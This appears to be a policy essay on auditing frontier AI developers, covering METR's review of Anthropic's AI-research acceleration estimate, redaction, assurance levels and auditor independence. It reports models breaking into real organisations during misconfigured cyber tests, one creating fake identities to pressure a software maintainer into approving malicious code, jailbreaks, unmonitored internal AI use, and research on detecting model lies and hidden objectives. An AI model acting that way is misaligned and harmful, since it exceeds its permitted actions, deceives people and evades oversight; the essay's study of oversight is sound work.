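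All these figures are above 1, which is fairly strong evidence that progress has sped up, but the evidence that it has doubled is weaker. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR's staff did not all agree, and the effect on messier work could be smaller.

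METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, so whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could depend on whether gains from other causes count. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers at Anthropic had seen "signs of life".

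Readers can't check most of this. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says it saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. For instance, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but the analysis behind that finding was redacted.

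Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, since its chief executive had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but a company that wanted only to protect its commercial lead would redact the same information.

The loss matters more because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same data might have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5, and the public cannot tell which team interpreted it better.

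Anthropic also narrowed the project partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject, so outsiders still depend on the company's own account of how much computing power it devotes to safety.

### Failures inside the company

A model can pass every test while its developer makes serious mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that risk report, points out that Anthropic changed an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered the eleven-month gap in its filters. When it made the earlier rating, the company didn't know that some of its protections were switched off. Anthropic found that gap itself, but another problem came to light only during preparations for an outside review.

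Anthropic found its models' first three known break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material to share with METR. The transcripts included a fourth break-in, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January.

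METR's request for material prompted Anthropic to search again before METR had reviewed anything, much as preparing water-quality reports may have led suppliers to improve their procedures. The second search covered about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was far more thorough than the first, but it depended on one Anthropic model to recognise misconduct by others.

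All four incidents had the same cause. An outside firm had built the tests and told the model it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the firm's environment was misconfigured and the connection was live. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these break-ins and a separate incident in British government testing partly to a failure of operational security. It also blames two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

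Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, but even an attentive reader of those cards could not have known that a badly configured test would let a model act on the faults against real organisations.

OpenAI has had problems similar to Anthropic's. In October 2026, reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, whom OpenAI had given access to its systems, reported that parts of the company's internal AI activity had gone unmonitored.

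### Government testing

Governments have tested models too, often before release. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that AISI found seven universal jailbreaks, all since fixed. If OpenAI had relied on its own testing, it could have published a truthful account of its safeguards without knowing about these jailbreaks.

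In a cybersecurity test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI was not looking for misconduct, but in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code, as Bot Mutiny notes. AISI has found no evidence of actual harm.

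Nine in 43 is 21%, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Even 11% would be alarming in a product, but the testers had turned off the cyber safeguards that protect Anthropic's general releases and had deliberately connected the model to the internet. AISI no longer does this as standard. The incident exposed a weakness in AISI's practice as well as in the model, and AISI published its own report of what had happened and a later investigation.

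Governments can also delay a release, which METR cannot. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*. OpenAI released the model to the public about two weeks later, on 9 July. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities, and Anthropic later re-released them. A delay gives assessors time to find problems while the developer can still fix them, although two weeks is a short time to assess a model that can work alone for days.

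### How much do reviewers miss?

Reviews like these are still rare. METR's *Updates* list ten reviews or tests of a particular developer's models, reports or monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026. Seven concern Anthropic and three concern OpenAI. The list leaves out some larger projects, including the eleven-week assessment and a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For that pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk of AI agents inside these companies operating outside their developers' control.

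Nearly all of this work was voluntary. METR names Amazon as a fifth partner in its pilot risk assessments, but not xAI, which published almost nothing about its models' risks in 2025. Companies that invite reviewers probably have less to hide than those that don't, so the findings at Anthropic may understate the problems elsewhere. Even at Anthropic, which invites outside review, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report when Mowshowitz wrote about the report that month.

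Nobody knows how many problems the reviewers failed to find. In one of the few measurements available, Anthropic's first search for break-ins found three of the four incidents that a wider search later confirmed. A developer could roughly estimate the number that reviewers miss by hiring two teams to examine the same records separately. If the first team found ten problems and the second found eight, including four of the first team's ten, then the second team caught 40% of the problems the first team found. If it also caught 40% of all the problems, there would be 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so about six would remain undiscovered.

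The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to notice the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones. It also requires a developer to open its records twice, and no developer is publicly known to have done that.

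## When information must stay confidential, what makes an audit a reliable substitute?

For some records, a developer is right to give access only to a few reviewers. Publishing them in full would let any reader check the developer's claims, but it would also help attackers, thieves and competitors. An auditor can read the confidential material and publish conclusions from it. How far readers can rely on those conclusions depends on what the auditor sees, who controls the report and who pays for it.

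### What publication would give away

Developers keep several kinds of information confidential, and publishing them would hurt different people. An account of how a filter decides what to block would help someone get past it, which could harm anyone. Test questions about weapons can also be dangerous, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some questions and answer keys contain information that should not circulate widely. Publishing a test would also spoil it, because a developer could train its next model on the answers.

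Publishing details of a company's security would help thieves steal its model, and a stolen model without filters would endanger people outside the company too. Training methods and computing budgets mainly interest competitors, so revealing them would mostly hurt the developer.

A developer may also want to hide a result only because it is embarrassing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* acknowledges that a company could attract public or regulatory scrutiny by disclosing that its internal models work with little human oversight, and that publishing only a summary cannot fully remove this risk. But disclosure is supposed to bring scrutiny, so wanting to avoid it is a poor reason for secrecy.

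| Information | Who could exploit it | Who would be hurt | What a developer could usually publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter details and working jailbreaks** | Attackers | The public | Success rates, number of attempts, products covered |
| **Hazardous test questions and answers** | People seeking weapons | The public | Subject, number of questions, scoring method, a harmless sample |
| **Security arrangements** | Thieves | The developer and the public | The standard met, and the outline of any outside test |
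| **Training methods and computing budgets** | Competitors | Mainly the developer | Relative or delayed figures |
| **Embarrassing results** | Critics and customers | The developer | The result itself |

Secrecy gives only partial protection. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that people can extract training data from a model, copy its abilities or jailbreak it using only the programming interface that customers use.

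In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), a person familiar with past dealings says that what AI companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For example, the share of computing power a company gives to automated research could reveal its strategy to a competitor, but an evaluator needs that figure to judge how much AI is helping to build its successors.

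### Tiered disclosure

The usual solution is to give the public a summary, the regulator more detail, and the auditor full access. Kolt and colleagues proposed a version of this for reports on risks and training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* applies the idea to models that a company uses in-house, and suggests two ways to give the public more information. A developer could delay public disclosure, for example by telling auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones and telling everyone else a little later. It could also publish relative figures, such as that its use of internal models had doubled since January, without revealing how many chips they ran on.

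In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a federal reporting system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The system would cover companies that have started or completed training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI borrowed this timing from the schedule for listed companies' reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

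California already receives summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every quarter, but developers largely decide what goes into them. ARI's filings would focus on measures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs a person had reviewed. Developers could add their own estimates, such as researcher hours saved, but only as a supplement. The public would get summaries of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus an annual government report combining all the companies' data.

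To avoid punishing honesty, ARI would also penalise developers for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone or for an error they corrected in good faith. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith.

Neither incentive works unless someone can detect a false report. The public can't, because it never sees the filing, and a regulator that only reads filings knows only what the developer has told it. Someone has to go inside the company and compare the filing with what happens there.

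### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels measure how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible (estimate of January 2026) | Rough cost |
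|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through a programming interface; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months | Some internals of key systems, with mitigations removable; samples of logs; incident records; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
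| **AAL-3: high** | Years | All models and training data; any process, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | Only that nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the experts | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

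Suppose a company says it has trained no models besides those on its list. At AAL-1, the auditor largely has to accept the list. At AAL-2, the auditor can check it against a sample of computing records, but would miss a model trained on machines outside the sample. An AAL-3 auditor could account for all large training runs, and would be fooled only if someone had corrupted the monitoring. An AAL-4 audit is meant to detect that corruption too. Brundage and colleagues think such audits may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

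Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Cost is not a serious obstacle at these levels. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company at the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. The two highest levels depend on technology that did not exist when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and their projected dates for reaching them assumed large investments.

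METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length, interviews and use of internal data, but it examined one question and did not include access to the models. The outside investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was much more limited. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, could not query the main model involved, and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. The investigation had a narrower purpose than an audit, but it fell short of even AAL-1 in time and access to the model.

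### Scope, access and method

An audit can be accurate and still mislead readers who assume it covers more than it does. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might test a model thoroughly and confirm that its filters work, while one group of users has no filters, as was the case with Anthropic's contractors. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only in-house, its computing hardware, and how it makes safety decisions.

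Companies can also leave things out. Auditors can look for omissions by comparing the computing power a company has used with the training runs it has declared, or by checking random samples of records. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. Ordinary readers are too trusting of silence, which weakens Grossman's unravelling argument. An auditor can partly fix this by treating a withheld record as a bad sign and saying so publicly.

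How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. With black-box access, an auditor can send a model requests and read its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the model's internal calculations, and with gray-box access, some of them. Developers resist giving deeper access because it exposes more of their secrets.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much deeper access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each one could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was. They used three tasks:

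- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different question, deeper access was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, a first look inside the model was crucial, but going further in added little. For unfamiliar kinds of lie, more access did not always help.

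An auditor who can't see inside a model may therefore be able to use more queries instead, which would protect trade secrets. But this substitution worked worst where the developer might be cheating, which is when an audit matters most. The first two tasks used small classifiers the researchers had built, so the results do not show how much access an audit of a frontier model would need. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment with a language model that had a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team limited to the programming interface did not.

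Access has limited use if the company chooses the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and pass marks, preferably in writing before they see any results, and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. The investigators at OpenAI had little room to widen theirs because their seven questions were fixed in advance. Auditors should also keep their test questions private, and can plant distinctive markers in them to detect later whether a developer trained a model on the test.

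Deep access creates risks, because an auditor who holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. AI companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, measures under discussion include having a company's staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

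Having company staff watch evaluators may protect secrets, but employees might not raise awkward matters in front of a colleague. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence. Banning evaluators from working at two companies would also make it harder for them to compare developers. In company takeovers, bidders often use a "clean team", whose members can read the target's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest adapting this for AI. Evaluators could also read the most sensitive documents on the AI developer's premises, as Illinois will allow.

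### Who controls the report

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. Until at least 5 October, however, both companies were privately asking for strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

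Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. Newer firms must let Anthropic review and approve their reports until they are more familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports, though it normally removes confidential details. It said evaluators could disclose any large cuts.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. An evaluator with these rights can say that a risk is high but may be unable to show why. Readers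 then have to trust the evaluator's judgement, as they did when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Auditors can make redactions easier to trust by judging them separately. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redaction decisions against four criteria. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration, so that the company does not make the final decision. They would also have an auditor attest that any published summary is fair. If that rule had applied to Anthropic's August report, the auditor would have had to decide whether "not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described an estimate just below 2. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a stronger proposal, a legal right for auditors to publish critical findings.

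### How soon a finding goes out of date

OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between June and November 2026, so an annual audit that ended in May would have covered none of them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as that part changes. An auditor could examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review a model at each release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight. If someone switched off a filter the day after an annual audit, it could stay off for a year until the next audit, whereas an automated check could raise an alarm the same day.

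Each audit report should also list the changes that would invalidate its conclusions, such as a new model version or a change to the model's protections. If one occurred, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level. Nobody would pay attention to certificates if every small update cancelled them. But it is hard to say how big a change has to be to count, because developers update their models constantly and there is no agreed measure of when a change matters.

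### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access still has a reason to overlook problems if the company under audit can hire someone else next year. The best evidence on this comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

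1. The plant no longer chose its auditor. The experimenters assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, instead of a fee negotiated with the plant.
3. A separate technical team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. At least 52% of plants were therefore wrongly reported as compliant. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. That improvement was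 modest, but it happened without any change to the pollution limits, only because the regulator had begun to get accurate reports.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and were more honest under the new ones, so the old system's problem was not just that it attracted dishonest people. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

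An example shows why the changes reinforce each other. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years, for a total of $1 million. If a critical report halves the chance of keeping the client, it costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If an inspector re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $2.5 million to outweigh that loss, since 0.2 × $2.5 million = $500,000. But if a regulator assigns the auditors and pays them from a common fund, a critical report loses them no business, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

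AI audits will be harder to re-check than audits of smokestack emissions. A second team can rerun a test of a model and compare the results, much as it can re-measure a plant's emissions, but it can't measure whether a company's risk of catastrophe is really "very low". Because two honest auditors could disagree about that risk, a regulator could more fairly punish an auditor for misreporting a test than for reaching the wrong overall conclusion.

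### What changed after Enron

American financial auditors had a similar conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. An auditor in that position could lose more than the audit fee by upsetting the client. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002.

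The act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It gave the job of hiring the auditor to independent directors instead of the managers whose accounts are under review. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job with the client. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee a profession that had largely policed itself. The board sets standards, inspects auditors' work and can fine or ban them.

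Congress did not adopt anything like Gujarat's central pool, so companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, and a deficient audit does not mean the accounts were false. Even so, two decades of inspection had not made careful auditing routine. Without the inspections, nobody outside the firms would have known how common the deficiencies were.

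### The audits now planned

The AI audits planned so far are closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who checks the auditor's work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gujarat, old rules** | The plant | The plant | No routine re-checks |
| **Gujarat, new rules** | Random assignment | A central pool | A separate team, at random |
| **US listed companies** | Independent directors | The company | The PCAOB |
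| **Illinois, from 2028** | The developer | The developer | The state receives a redacted report |
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic invites METR | METR's donors | No outside body |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | Anthropic | Anthropic | No outside body; no agreed standards |
| **ARI's plan, final phase** | The developer chooses one, the government another | Developers, through a fund run by the regulator | The government |

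Illinois will ban audit fees that depend on the findings, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The companies that signed the White House accord will also choose their own auditors, unless the government adds rules on how auditors are chosen.

Anthropic has been fairly open about the problem of a developer paying its own evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the developer they assess. Yet it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that when Anthropic announced the arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect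 to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, although there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in reassuring them. This conflict is less direct than the one created by Arthur Andersen's consulting work, but similar enough to be a concern.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a grade that would make such conflicts visible. The grade is the lowest of an audit's scores on three measures, one of which is the auditor's relationship to the company. On that measure, a company reviewing itself scores 0, a separate team in the same company scores 1, and an outside firm paid by the company scores 2. Only a third party such as a regulator or insurer can score 3. An audit by Accenture could therefore never get the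 top grade, however good its evidence.

Donations can free auditors from relying on fees, but they can also create other financial ties to developers. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need to sell audits. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* says the lab had done no paid evaluations and received nothing directly from AI developers in 2025. But 32% of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted gifts, and Transluce refuses money that comes with editorial control. Still, according to Brundage and colleagues, auditors in other industries often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees as a threat to independence.

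Such a limit would be hard to apply to an AI auditor with few other customers. A firm would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each one to 15% of its income, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. Auditors could take on other kinds of work, or regulators could set a higher limit for AI. A common fund would solve more of the problem, because a developer that pays a fixed levy can't punish an auditor by withholding it.

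### Government inspectors or private auditors

ARI would have the government do the examining, at least at first. ARI distinguishes compliance, or whether a developer follows its safety framework, from adequacy, or whether the framework is good enough. It treats adequacy as a matter of public policy, so only the government could decide it. Compliance is more technical, and accredited private firms could eventually help check it.

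ARI's plan has three phases. Government examiners would start alone, because ARI thinks no healthy market for private auditors exists yet. Once there were enough accredited firms for a particular risk, each developer would also choose one to examine the developer for that risk. In the final phase, two private firms would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review. The plan also includes a cap on how much of a firm's income may come from one developer, regular rotation, and limits on staff moving between examiners and developers. The government would keep doing some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills.

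Government inspectors have clear advantages. A developer can't dismiss them, and they don't depend on it for business. They can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons and act on a dangerous flaw instead of only reporting it. ARI compares them to the Federal Reserve's permanent teams that supervise the largest American banks.

The main argument for private auditors is that governments struggle to hire enough experts. AI companies pay far more than most public agencies. Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and speed. ARI agrees in part. It thinks the government could maintain the expertise but probably could not examine every developer and risk continuously. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like the PCAOB to oversee private auditors. It could pay more than the government does, but the government would have to approve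 its standards.

Inspectors can also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration could try to influence such inspectors' findings to help a company it favours or hurt a critic of its policies. The government can be secretive too. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations had to ask the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. ARI itself complains that the administration has been blocking model releases without specifying its criteria.

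Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have also attacked some private evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body. If the companies that pay for audits also wrote the rules for them, auditors would have about as little independence as accountants had before the Enron scandal.

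Using two examiners, as ARI proposes, is useful because their conflicts of interest differ. A private firm may want to keep a client and a government inspector may want to please a minister or president, so they are less likely to overlook the same problem. ARI's final phase loses some of this benefit by using two private firms, though the government would still pick one of them and do a share of all examinations. Comparing the examiners' findings helps the public only if someone publishes the disagreement, and under ARI's plan a marked difference leads to a review but not necessarily to a public report.

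## When does disclosure become performative?

As a working test, a disclosure is performative if it would read the same whether or not the mitigation worked, or if no reader could act on the difference. A developer could meet every deadline in SB 53 with performative documents that don't show whether its protections work. Auditors can check a developer's claims only if those claims are specific enough to test.

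### Two statements about one filter

Suppose a developer has a filter that should block requests for help with biological weapons. It could publish this:

> We protect our models with robust, industry-leading safeguards against biological misuse, which we continually test and improve.

Or it could publish this:

> In March, outside testers made 2,000 varied attempts to get past our biological misuse filter, and 60 succeeded (3%). The filter does not cover customers who fine-tune the model. If more than 5% of attempts succeed in any monthly test, we will suspend answers on virology until we have fixed the problem.

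The developer could publish the first statement whether its filter stopped 99% of attacks or 40%, and even if someone had switched the filter off for a group of users. The second statement would be false if 600 attempts had succeeded. Because of the second statement, a customer who fine-tunes the model also knows to add a filter, and a regulator can ask for April's figure and check whether the developer kept its promise.

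Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the filter works, or odds of 4 to 1. A statement should change those odds only to the extent that the developer would be more likely to publish it with a working filter than with a broken one. The developer is about equally likely to publish the vague statement either way, so the odds stay at about 4 to 1. If a developer with a working filter is nine times as likely to publish the specific statement as one with a broken filter, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. The reader still can't be certain, because the developer may have run a weak test or lied.

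The test does not measure motives, since a sincere company can write the first statement and a cynical one can publish good figures. Passing it is only a minimum, because a 3% failure rate may be far too high for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Even a precise figure is performative if the office that receives it has no staff to read it.

Seven conditions make performative disclosure more likely, and each calls for a different remedy.

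### The developer writes the standard and can rewrite it

The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination but did not clearly define it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman's 1992 article, which Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises, argues that American employers therefore had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. Many set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These were visible signs of effort, but an employer could have all of them and still hire as before. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. Edelman later found that judges had begun to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped to define the law that was supposed to constrain them.

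SB 53 openly gives developers a similar role, because each one writes the framework it must follow. In November 2025, ARI objected that the act would let a large company declare that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy, and the act would not require it to reduce a catastrophic risk it found in a model already on sale. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates the act against ten principles and gives it the top mark on none, concluding that it provides only "disclosure of intentions". That conclusion goes a little too far, since developers must also summarise test results and report some incidents. A few of the principles, such as respect for intellectual property in training data, also have little to do with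 catastrophic risk.

If a developer announced, like ARI's imaginary company, that it did nothing about biological weapons, customers and legislators would at least know and could respond. A framework that sounds careful but commits the company to very little is a bigger problem, and there is good evidence that such frameworks are common.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 developers. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored every framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others checked the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

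| Area | Median framework | Best existing wording on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifying risks** | 16% | 47% |
| **Analysing and evaluating risks** | 17% | 39% |
| **Treating risks, including mitigations** | 21% | 54% |
| **Governance** | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The right-hand column shows what a company would score if it copied the strongest wording that any of the 12 had used on each criterion. Copying this wording would triple the median score, so scientific uncertainty can't be the only reason for weak frameworks. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that banks use. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

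The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding, since they come from industries with decades of practice. SaferAI also scored only what companies had written, so a company with good safety practices that wrote little down would score badly, and one that set its danger thresholds far too high could score well. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Some of the frameworks are now out of date, including Anthropic's, which the company replaced in February 2026.

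Two of the 12 companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both made some commitments vaguer. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in an emergency. The final version, in August, dropped the promise of testing and said xAI "may" notify law enforcement. It also left out the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, which Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded. Google DeepMind's old framework listed a doubling of the pace of AI research, compared with 2020 to 2024, as an example of a dangerous acceleration. The new one referred only to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". METR could test whether Anthropic's progress had doubled, but would have struggled to test whether the acceleration was "substantial".

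A company that weakens its written safety policy may not have weakened its practices, and it may have good reasons to abandon a threshold that it set badly. Outsiders can judge those reasons only if the company discloses them. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, it published a long explanation that critics could at least dispute.

A company can also write a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, but SaferAI scored its existing safety policy because that was more comprehensive. OpenAI also has two frameworks. If a company commits to less in the document that a state can enforce than in its voluntary one, the legal duty adds less than it seems to.

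The full remedy is a minimum standard that developers do not write themselves. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues for one, and objects that no existing or proposed law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. The EU comes closer than the American states because the AI Act requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, though a company still proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable. As a smaller remedy, legislators could require developers to give 30 days' notice before weakening a commitment, with the old and new wording side by side, whereas SB 53 lets them announce a change afterwards.

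### No result could prove the claim false

Most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, so no outcome would break the promise. OpenAI's promise to use risk tiers had a similar qualification, which makes it hard to prove that the company broke it.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. SaferAI's ideal is a limit that states a probability and a size of harm, for example less than a 1% chance each year of causing more than $500 million in damage. This would make a company's reasoning clearer, but its claim to be within the limit would be hard to disprove. If the true chance were 10%, the company would still have a 90% chance of avoiding such damage that year, and could then cite the result as evidence that its claim was right.

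Claims about tests are easier to refute. SaferAI asks companies to pair a measure of danger with a measure of protection. A developer might promise that if its model beats experts at planning virology experiments, it will have a filter that stops at least 99% of attacks before it releases the model. An auditor can check both the model's performance and the filter's. The 99% threshold may be too low, but stating it lets people challenge it.

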